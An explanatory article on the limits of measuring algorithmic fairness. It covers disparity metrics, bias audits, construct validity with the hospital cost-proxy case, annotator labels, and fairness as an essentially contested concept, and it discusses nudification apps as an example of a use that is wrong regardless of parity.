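# The limits of measuring fairness, and when a use of AI is wrong whatever its disparities

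## Two questions to ask of a system that decides about people

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated systems treat the people they score, sort or select. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, and courts to estimate who will commit a crime if released before trial. Researchers mostly judge a system by comparing how many members of each group, such as a race or sex, it accepts and how often it is wrong about them. A difference between groups in a system's outcomes or errors is a *disparity*, and judging a system by measuring its disparities is *disparity analysis*. This method is limited because fairness is a disputed idea that no single number fully captures, and because some uses of a system would be wrong even if every group fared the same.

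### A loan model and a nudification app

A lender's model uses facts such as an applicant's employment and credit history to estimate how likely that person is to repay. A common complaint about lending, whether staff or software make the decisions, is that some groups fare worse than others. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, analysed more than 30 million applications for US home-purchase mortgages from 2018 to 2024. After adjusting for the lender and for applicants' finances, they found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants. The characteristics visible in the data explained at most 41% of the gap. These figures illustrate the complaint, but they cover the whole market, so they do not show a fault in any particular model, and lenders may know things about applicants that the public records omit.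 If approvals and mistakes were spread equally across groups, a main ground for the complaint would disappear.

US law can treat such a gap as unlawful even if nobody intended it, under a doctrine called disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed the doctrine from the main federal regulation on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The doctrine still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and to lending under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

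DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake picture of her naked. It was an early tool for what people now call nudification, the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Vice tested it on more than a dozen pictures for *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. Given a photograph of a man, the app replaced his trousers with a vulva. Its anonymous maker said this was because nude images of women were easier to find online, and hoped to create a male version too.

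In terms of disparity analysis, DeepNude performed very unequally across the sexes, and its maker planned a male version to close the gap. That version would have answered no serious complaint about the app. The law professor Danielle Citron told Vice that it was an "invasion of sexual privacy", and a woman whose picture someone feeds into the app has that complaint whether or not it also works on men. The maker withdrew the app within days. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) quoted critics who objected to the app's purpose and feared that copies would keep circulating.

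Nudification has since become much more common. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that users of the chatbot Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The European Union's ban on nudification systems took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

There is a large disparity here as well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable AI models built to depict identifiable people, many of them evidently meant for sexual images. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Of the roughly 2,000 models the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women. That figure matters because it shows who bears the harm and suggests something about the attitudes behind it. But making thousands more models of men could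 bring it down to 50%, and that would wrong more people without helping any of the women.

### Relative treatment and permissible use

The two cases show that there are two separate questions to ask about a *use*, meaning a system together with its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. The first is how the use treats groups relative to one another. The second is whether anyone should use the system for this purpose at all.

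*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, discusses permissible use in terms of *legitimacy*, meaning whether an institution is entitled to make a given decision about people by a given method. The term suits lenders, schools and police forces better than it suits DeepNude, whose user is not an institution and is not deciding anything about the woman in the photograph. For cases like that, it is enough to ask whether the use is permissible.

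Both questions also apply to lending. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that a model that can only grant or refuse a loan leaves out other options, such as a longer loan at lower interest. A lender could refuse the same share of applicants from every group and still face the objection that it should have offered something else. The two cases differ in where the main fault lies.

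The question about groups requires saying which groups count, because any scoring system is meant to treat people differently. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, reserves the word discrimination for treatment that systematically puts one social group at a disadvantage. An employer who rejects left-handed applicants behaves irrationally, but handedness does not limit people's prospects across schooling, housing, credit and work. Race and sex have done so in many societies, and children usually inherit the disadvantages attached to their parents' race. A *protected group* is a group defined by such a characteristic, normally one that discrimination law lists. Comparing these groups can also help detect deliberate exclusion. A decision maker who wants to exclude women without saying so can sort applicants by first name, and the resulting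 disparity may be the only visible sign.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A *score* is a number that a model gives to a person, usually an estimate of how likely an outcome is. A *threshold* is the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. If a lender uses a model to score the risk of default (failure to repay) and refuses everyone who scores above the threshold, the model has *flagged* those people.

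In one hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 500 would default if they all got loans. This default rate is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple. The model flags 500 people, 350 of them correctly.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, loan refused | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Not flagged, loan granted | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The numbers in this table are enough to calculate the rates on which most disparity analysis relies.

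| Rate | What it measures | In this group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that has the predicted property | 500 of 1,000, or 50% |
| Selection rate | share of the group that gets the decision in question, here a loan | 500 of 1,000, or 50% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged people who have the property | 350 of 500, or 70% |
| False negative rate | share of people with the property whom the system misses | 150 of 500, or 30% |
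| False positive rate | share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags | 150 of 500, or 30% |

The positive predictive value and the false positive rate both depend on the same 150 people, good payers who got no loan, but the two measures have different denominators. The positive predictive value is calculated over everybody the model flagged, and the false positive rate over everybody who would have repaid. The difference is hard to see here because both totals happen to be 500. Suppose instead that the lender raises the threshold, so that the model flags only 300 people, 240 of them correctly and 60 wrongly. The positive predictive value is now 80%, while the false positive rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and in this case 260 future defaulters get their loans, a false negative rate of 52%.

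In tables like this, the meaning of "positive" depends on the use. Here it means flagged for default, which is bad for the applicant, whereas in hiring a positive result usually means getting the job. *Classification*, the textbook's chapter on the mathematics, identifies this reversal as a frequent source of confusion. Such tables also assume that the lender knows who would have repaid. A bank never learns this about the people it turned away, so in practice analysts have to estimate part of the right-hand column.

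### Three standards of equality

Researchers have proposed dozens of formal definitions of fairness, but *Classification* reduces them to three basic ideas. Each makes some quantity equal across groups.

Under *equal selection rates*, the same share of each group gets the loan, regardless of how many of its members would repay. This standard is appealing when everyone wants the same decision, or when the records of who defaulted are unreliable. It is also easy to meet in an unfair way. When hiring, a company could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, hire the same share of each, and then point to the poor performance of the people it chose carelessly.

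*Equal error rates* compare the model's decisions with what people actually do. Under this standard, applicants who would repay are equally likely to be wrongly refused in every group, and the model misses the same share of future defaulters in each group. Mitchell and colleagues associate this standard with the point of view of the people being assessed. A reliable payer cares about the chance of being mistaken for an unreliable one.

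When a lender decides on an application, it knows the applicant's score but not the outcome, so it wants a given score to mean the same risk of default for everyone. If 30% of the White applicants with a certain score default, then 30% of the Black applicants with that score should too. This is *calibration* within groups. For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is equal positive predictive value. Each of the three standards expresses a recognisable idea of equal treatment, but no system can meet all three when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

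### What a bias audit covers

A bias audit is an official form of disparity analysis. New York City (2021) passed a law that forbids employers to screen job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The audit must include a test for disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how an auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the department's example, a résumé-screening tool passes 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. It passes 52% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool scores people but doesn't select them, the auditor compares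 the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

The required calculations cover only one of the three standards, equal selection rates. They include no error rates, because nobody has to find out which rejected applicants would have done the job well. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action on an audit's findings, although general anti-discrimination law still applies.

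Another example in the rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82, and White applicants do so at 0.58 times the rate of the highest-scoring group. The required audit doesn't cover whether an employer should score people for culture fit or whether software can detect it, so an auditor could report these figures accurately without considering either question.

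### Three strengths of "irrelevant"

Critics sometimes call disparity analysis irrelevant to a use of AI they oppose. "Irrelevant" can mean three claims of very different strength, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that disparity analysis cannot show that a use is permissible. Mitchell and colleagues hold that someone who rejects the goal a model serves will find the model unacceptable whatever fairness measures it meets. They add that the mathematical definitions do not address whether any of the available actions are acceptable. A version of DeepNude that undressed men and women of every race equally well would pass a test of equal performance and still be wrong. Equal results therefore do not make a use permissible, though a grave disparity could still be enough to condemn one.

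Barocas and colleagues write that the question of legitimacy "should precede other fairness questions". This might mean asking it earlier or giving its answer more weight, and one doesn't require the other. For example, a city deciding whether to adopt a scoring system may need to know how the system's errors are distributed across groups before it can judge whether adoption is justified, even if it gives justification more weight.

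Barocas and colleagues' boldest claim is that disparity analysis can do harm. They argue that debating distribution inside a fundamentally unjust institution is at best a waste of time and at worst gives the institution legitimacy it does not deserve. Their example is software that analyses faces. If people object that a government will use it for oppression, cutting its error rate for one racial group does not answer the objection, and may even make the tool work better against that group. They also observe that many firms have adopted the language of fairness because equal results between groups are fairly easy to deliver, which lets the firms avoid addressing the harder complaint. An employer could do this if its culture-fit score had good impact ratios.

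Critics fear that comparing error rates between groups will distract people from asking whether a use is permissible. How often this happens is a factual matter, and the comparison can also lead people to that question. According to *Classification*, in the same textbook, reporting error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data and build better models. If nobody can bring down the error rate for some group, that failure is itself a reason to doubt whether machine learning belongs in the decision.

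## How a social concept is turned into a number

The audit of the "culture fit" tool in New York's example assumes that the scores measure culture fit. Social scientists call culture fit a *construct*, an abstract property that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Creditworthiness, medical need and the risk of crime are also constructs. The procedure that turns a construct into a number is its *operationalization*.

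Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms described in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. They propose measurement modelling, a standard method in the quantitative social sciences that computer scientists have mostly not adopted. It involves writing down every assumption that connects the construct to the number and testing those assumptions before anyone uses the number.

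### Height and socioeconomic status

Jacobs and Wallach start with height, which is about as easy to measure as anything. Even here somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once those decisions are made, each reading follows a simple equation:

measurement = true value + error

If a ruler used to measure a person's height reads slightly too high as often as too low, the errors cancel out. Three readings of 169, 170.5 and 170.5 cm average 170 cm, and more readings will bring the average closer to the person's true height.

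This stops working when the errors tend to go in one direction, and it distorts comparisons between groups when that tendency is stronger in one group than in another. Heights on dating sites are an example. Scientific American's *Users Of Online Dating Services Often Fib* (2007) reported on a study in which 53% of men and 39% of women had misstated their height. The study covered 40 people of each sex, so the difference is only five or six people and is weak evidence by itself. Jacobs and Wallach cite a fuller finding from *Separating Fact From Fiction*, by Toma, Hancock and Ellison, that both sexes exaggerate their height but men do so more often and by more.

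Suppose that men add 2 cm to their height on average and women add 1 cm. Anyone who uses the profiles to estimate the height difference between the sexes will overstate it by 1 cm. Collecting more profiles won't help, because averaging removes random error but not bias. Similarly, part of any measured disparity may come from the measurement itself, and a faulty measurement can also hide a real disparity.

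Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, has no ruler at all. The simplest approach is to use income as a *proxy*, meaning something observable that stands in for what one wants to know. This involves two assumptions, which Jacobs and Wallach write as equations:

status = income

income = recorded income

Income alone understates the socioeconomic status of an artist with a low income and a large fortune. A fuller measure would add wealth, education and occupation, but then someone has to decide how much each counts.

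The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, the British benefits system. Jacobs and Wallach recount an investigation by Human Rights Watch, which found that the system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period and treated the total as monthly income. A person who earned £1,000 a month might be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. If both payments fell within the same period, the system calculated the benefit as though the person earned £2,000 a month. Many people, especially those with irregular paydays, received much less than they were entitled to. The mistake was to assume that every one-month period contains exactly one month's pay. Income was a sensible thing to look at, and the payments in the records were real.

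### Four stages from concept to score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a framework adapted from political science to divide measurement into stages, from concept to score. They focus mainly on testing generative AI, but they note that the framework also suits other systems. Their running example is text that demeans social groups.

| Stage | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
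| Everyday concept | All the meanings people attach to the idea | Anything that anyone might call demeaning, about any group |
| Explicit definition | The chosen meaning, tied to things one can observe | Phrases that liken women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases |
| Scoring procedure | The tools and rules that produce numbers | Instructions for the people who count such phrases, and a rule for adding up the counts |
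| Application | Numbers for a particular set of cases | Counts for a sample of a system's outputs |

Separating the stages is useful because people can disagree about each one for different reasons. Someone who complains that the list of phrases leaves out common slurs is disputing the definition. Someone who discovers that the software skips one of the counts when it adds them up has found a fault in the scoring procedure, though the definition may be good. Finding a fault in the software takes technical knowledge, but finding a gap in the definition does not. Members of the groups in question might object, for instance, that the definition overlooks the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

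People can challenge a definition only if somebody has written it down. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often go straight from the everyday concept to the scoring procedure. The definition then exists only implicitly, in code and in instructions to staff, where few outsiders can examine it. An applicant who wanted to challenge a culture-fit score would first have to find out what its makers meant by culture.

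Their framework also includes what they call interrogation, or checking whether the numbers can be trusted. The checks cover reliability and validity.

### Reliability

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which means that measuring an unchanged construct again later should give a similar number.

Their main example is the value-added model, which many US school districts have used to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. A widely used version called EVAAS treats a pupil's score as the sum of the district average, the effects of the pupil's current and earlier teachers, and random error. The model rates each teacher as average until the pupils' results provide enough evidence to move the rating up or down.

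Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years of experience, received a value-added score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach, who take the case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, consider it extremely unlikely that the quality of anyone's teaching would change so much in a year. Establishing how unreliable the model was overall would require the scores of many teachers over successive years. But Clifford's case shows the danger of acting on a single year's score, since a school that dismissed him after the first year would never have seen how much his score changed.

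A retest would also have exposed the problem in Universal Credit. The developers could have calculated each claimant's income several times, starting the one-month period on a different date each time, and checked whether the answers matched.

A measurement can be accurate even if its readings change over time. Most adults get shorter as they age, so an accurate ruler will give different readings over the decades. But stable readings don't show that a measurement is accurate, since a ruler with its first 3 cm missing will overstate a person's height by the same amount every day.

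### Seven aspects of validity

*Validity* is how far a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and describe seven aspects of it, combining ideas from political science, education and psychology.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | If income stands in for status, a chief executive ranks above a barista, as most people would expect |
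| Content validity | Does the operationalization cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records leave out crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests |
| Convergent validity | Do the numbers agree with sound measurements of the same construct? | Sarah Wysocki, a teacher, got a low value-added score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
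| Discriminant validity | Do the numbers track a different construct more closely than they should? | A measure of socioeconomic status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Do the numbers predict related facts that played no part in the calculation? | Taller people generally weigh more, so measurements of height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the numbers support what researchers already believe about the construct? | People of lower status tend to have worse health, and a good measure of status should reflect this |
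| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the numbers? | Value-added scores encouraged teachers to "teach to the test" |

Content validity is the most demanding of these. The makers of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, define reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Arrests are an incomplete record of crime, and better statistics can't change that. Content validity also depends on how a measure combines its parts. EVAAS adds up the effects of a pupil's teachers, though the real relationship may be more complicated. When people disagree about what a construct means, as they do about fairness, a single number is unlikely to cover it. Jacobs and Wallach ask anyone measuring such a construct to at least state which meaning they have chosen.

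Convergent validity can mislead. A tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crime will probably agree with other tools that do the same, and the agreement will hide their shared fault. Disagreement can also be hard to interpret. Wysocki's reviews and her score could not both have measured her teaching accurately, but the conflict alone doesn't show which was wrong.

Discriminant validity matters directly to disparity analysis. Constructs are often related, so a valid measure of one may correlate with another. In the United States, socioeconomic status and race are closely related for historical reasons, and a measure of status that showed no relation to race would probably be faulty. One therefore has to know what difference to expect before judging a measure by whether groups' scores differ. Jacobs and Wallach report that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more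 poor pupils, non-white pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. They concede that more effective teachers might avoid these schools, but they think it far more likely that the scores reflect the inequalities that the pupils face.

Computer scientists usually test a model by setting aside part of the data and checking whether the model predicts the outcomes recorded there. This test is useful, but if the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the construct, a model can pass and still fail to measure the construct itself.

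### The hospital that measured cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex conditions extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to help decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a leading example of this software, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million people a year.

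The software was meant to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Nobody can observe that in advance, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most, and the manufacturer used the future cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. The software predicted this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and past spending, but it did not use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

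Only 17.7% of the patients who qualified automatically were Black. At the cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues also found from clinical measurements that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

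The explanation was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic, time off work or childcare. The researchers also point to lower trust in the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. The software correctly predicted that hospitals would spend less on Black patients, and the programme treated lower spending as lower need.

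The researchers simulated selection based on health by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which a hospital cannot know when it selects patients. The figure is therefore a better guide to the size of the problem than to what new software could achieve.

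For a more practical estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
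| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost almost doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. The researchers accept that cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose, but add that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce spending overall.

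Doctors corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each score band as it did, but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The case has since become a test for methods of detecting this kind of fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes one such method, AEquity, which identified the target with the least racial bias using only 1,024 patient records.

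### Fair on the proxy, unfair on the construct

The hospital software would have passed a common fairness test, calibration, if its scores had been checked against cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Among the highest-scoring 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in a White patient but only $1,500 in a Black patient, because the Black patient gets less care. Software that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. The score is exactly right about cost for both, but it understates the Black patient's need. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means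 being racially biased on health". Better statistics or more data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because they would only have made the software better at predicting cost.

The same weakness affects the other standards that compare predictions with outcomes. Calculating a false positive rate, for instance, requires a record of who has the predicted property. If that record is a proxy, equal false positive rates show only that the system wrongly predicts the proxy equally often for the people in each group who lack it.

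A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could underestimate need among the same people whose costs underestimate it. If so, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers found. Their use of blood tests and blood pressure readings partly guards against this, but only for patients who had those tests. The hospital's original concern, however, was who would benefit from extra appointments. Some very sick patients may gain little from them, and a direct measure of illness cannot identify those patients.

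### Whether consequences belong to validity

Researchers discovered the problem with the hospital software by looking at whom it helped. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long disagreed about whether such effects are part of a score's validity or a separate matter. Jacobs and Wallach take the idea of consequential validity from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of what people take a score to mean and how they act on it, not of the test itself. Judging validity therefore includes examining the actual and possible consequences of using the score.

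Messick identified two main ways a measurement can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and pick up something irrelevant. A history exam written in difficult prose is too broad because it partly tests reading, so weak readers score lower than stronger readers who know the same amount of history. The hospital's cost measure had both faults, because it missed untreated illness and picked up differences in access to care.

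In Messick's view, bad consequences count against a score's validity only if they result from a fault of this kind. A test can measure its construct properly and still lead to bad outcomes for some group because the group actually differs on that construct. Messick classed this as a problem of social policy. On this account, a disparity is a reason to look for a measurement fault but not yet evidence of one.

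Some measurement specialists objected that including values and consequences "unduly burdens the concept" of validity. There is a good case for the objection, because people can agree on the factual question of whether a score is accurate and still disagree on the ethical question of whether to use it. If the word "invalid" covers both questions, someone who hears that a score is invalid can no longer tell whether to repair it or stop using it.

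Messick replied that values had always been part of validity. Words like "intelligence" and "competence" imply a judgement about what is worth having, and people act on that judgement when they use a test. This argument is persuasive when applied to the choice of construct. A hospital that chooses to measure need instead of cost is deciding whom its programme is for, and it cannot make that decision from data alone.

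The reply is weaker on the effects of an accurate score. Jacobs and Wallach hold that people should not use measurements where the consequences would compromise values they wish to uphold. That is reasonable advice, but using even a perfectly accurate score could have such consequences. Calling that score invalid would be misleading, because it suggests that better measurement would solve the problem. It is clearer to say that the score is accurate and using it is wrong.

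### Human labels as measurements

Cost comes from billing records, but in many systems the outcome that a model learns to predict is somebody's opinion. Software that detects offensive comments, for example, learns from comments that people, called annotators, have labelled as offensive or harmless. Developers usually treat these labels as correct, or "ground truth", and attribute disagreements between annotators to random noise.

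Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as an error-prone measurement instead. They begin with the equation that Jacobs and Wallach use for height, and then split the error into parts:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + circumstances of the moment

Annotators who check factual claims can make errors for different reasons. An ambiguous claim may confuse all of them. An annotator without medical knowledge may consistently reject a true statement about vitamin D. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is may still mark the claim false when distracted. Each kind of error has a different remedy, such as rewriting the item, choosing other annotators or giving annotators breaks, so treating them all as noise is wasteful.

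Some tasks may have no single true label. One person may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not. For such cases, Chew and colleagues replace the shared truth with an individual one, which is the common interpretation plus each person's stable departure from it. A majority vote discards these stable differences, even though they are not errors.

The researchers tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later the same four reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for clear ones. Part of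 that association is built in, because the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs from the pattern of the labels. When they counted an error only where annotators later rejected their own answer, the differences between annotators were large and the differences between items almost vanished. Certain annotators also tended to accept each other's reasoning.

Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits the idea of individual truths better than the idea of a shared truth. The evidence is suggestive at most. It comes from four people and one task, and the items varied almost as much as the reviewers in the analysis of the mutual reviews. The researchers point out that two annotators may agree because they share a bad habit.

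Disparity analysis is harder when a comment can have more than one correct label. Suppose a moderation system removes a comment that three annotators found offensive and one found harmless. If the developers settle the label by majority vote, the removal counts as correct. If the outvoted annotators mostly belong to one social group, the system's measured false positive rate for that group's comments will be lower than its members think it is.

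Developers often cite agreement between annotators as evidence that labels are sound, but high agreement can arise by chance. If two annotators each randomly mark 90% of comments as harmless, they will still agree on 82% of them. A reported agreement of 85% would then be barely better than guessing. Statisticians have measures that correct for this, but *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported none. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

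Correcting for chance agreement does not remove errors that everyone shares. As Caban writes, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Two accountants could have agreed to the dollar on what each patient's care cost, and the hospital's cost data would still have understated how ill the Black patients were.

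## Why there is no single agreed measure of fairness

People broadly agree on what it means for one patient to be sicker than another, so researchers could show that the hospital software misjudged medical need. People do not agree to the same extent about fairness. Two people can accept every figure in a lender's records and still disagree about whether the lender treats groups fairly. This is partly because fairness has several components, which people rank differently, and partly because some popular standards of equality mathematically cannot hold at the same time.

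### Essentially contested concepts

Two people who disagree about whether a picture is an oil painting can settle the matter by testing the paint, because they agree on what "oil painting" means. Testing the paint won't settle whether the picture is a work of art, because they disagree about how to use that term. The philosopher Gallie (1956) drew this contrast in *Essentially Contested Concepts* to introduce a class of ideas that includes art, democracy and social justice. An *essentially contested concept* is one whose proper use people keep disputing because they weigh its parts differently. Gallie thought that no argument can end such a dispute, but that people can still argue with good reasons and evidence.

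Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. The champions are whichever team plays best, but there are no points or judges, and the season never ends. Each team relies mainly on one quality of bowling, such as speed, direction, swerve or spin, though every bowler needs a little of each. Supporters rank these qualities differently, so each group sincerely believes that its own team is the champion. One team usually has the largest and loudest following, but its rivals' supporters accept this without changing their minds about who plays best.

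Gallie listed seven conditions. The table applies them to the sport and to fairness in systems that score people.

| Condition | In the sport | Fairness in scoring systems |
|---|---|---|
| The word expresses approval | Champions are the best team | To call a system fair is to commend it |
| The thing people value has several parts | Speed, direction, swerve, spin | Accurate scores, equal errors, equal access to loans or jobs |
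| People can rank the parts differently without contradiction | One team puts speed first | A lender may put accurate scores first, an applicant equal errors |
| Its requirements change with circumstances, and nobody can predict how | A change of light or ground favours a different style | New uses of software raise new complaints |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently and argues against them | Supporters try to convert one another | Companies and critics defend rival definitions |
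| All sides look back to an example whose authority they accept | An admired early team | Doubtful |
| Their rivalry plausibly helps to develop what was good in that example | Competition improves everyone's bowling | Doubtful |

Fairness clearly meets the first five conditions. The sixth is harder to meet because there is no single model of fair treatment that everyone imitates. Gallie had the same difficulty with democracy, and accepted a loose tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality as the model. The nearest equivalent for algorithmic fairness is the history of campaigns and laws against discrimination, which people on every side of the debate invoke. This history is a vague model, but fairness fits the conditions about as well as democracy does, and Gallie conceded that none of his own examples met all seven precisely.

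Whether the last condition is met depends on what the rivalry achieves. People arguing about definitions have had to state exactly what they want a system to equalise. But Gallie warned that competition between rival uses can hinder the activity it is supposed to improve, or have too many drawbacks. A company that can choose among dozens of definitions will probably find one that its system satisfies.

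Social justice is the closest of Gallie's own examples to fairness. He thought people used the term in two ways, to mean giving people what they have earned, or sharing what a decent life requires among everyone who cooperates to produce it. He found both in any morality worthy of the name, and even in the way parents urge children sometimes to show their worth and sometimes to help the family. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, identified a similar variety of ideals behind the formal definitions that computer scientists use. A designer might try to give everyone an equal chance of a benefit, minimise harm to the worst off, or reproduce the results of a world without discrimination. A lender could end up approving a different set of applicants under each of these aims.

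### Confusion and real disagreement

Gallie admitted that his first five conditions cannot distinguish an essentially contested concept from a muddled one. The supporters in his example might simply be using "champions" for two different achievements, bowling fast and bowling straight. Both teams could then succeed, and the supporters would have nothing to argue about once they separated the two meanings. Gallie added his last two conditions to answer this objection. If all the teams learned the game by imitating the same players, they have a common subject, namely what made those players good.

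Some disputes about algorithmic fairness arise only because people are measuring different things. One analyst may report a lender's false positive rate, which is the share of reliable payers it flags as risky, while another reports the share of its flags that are wrong. Their figures can differ even if they disagree about nothing. Other disputes remain after the measures are clarified. One analyst may hold that reliable payers in every group deserve the same chance of a loan, while the other holds that a flag should indicate the same risk in every group. They disagree about what the lender owes the same applicants, and the lender may be unable to meet both standards at once.

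Jacobs and Wallach argue that most well-known debates about fairness definitions are of this second sort. The participants start from different understandings of the construct, so they are debating values, even though they appear to be comparing operationalizations. Jacobs and Wallach ask people to state which understanding a number is supposed to measure. People can then check whether the number measures it well, which is a technical question, and argue separately and openly about whether it is the right understanding.

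One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is the debate between group fairness, which compares groups, and individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Computer scientists who favour individual fairness point out that a system can satisfy a standard for groups and still harm members of those groups. Jacobs and Wallach reply that there is no formula for deciding how much individual experience should matter. Individual fairness also depends on a measure of similarity, which is contested too. An employer has to decide, for instance, whether an applicant who took five years off to raise children is similar to one with five more years of work experience.

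If specialists settle these questions in mathematical language, the people most affected may not notice that anyone has made a choice. Regulation often leaves that choice to the specialists. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (2024) that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. International standards describe fairness as treatment that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Almost any of the rival definitions fits that wording, because it doesn't specify whose norms count or which discrimination is unjust.

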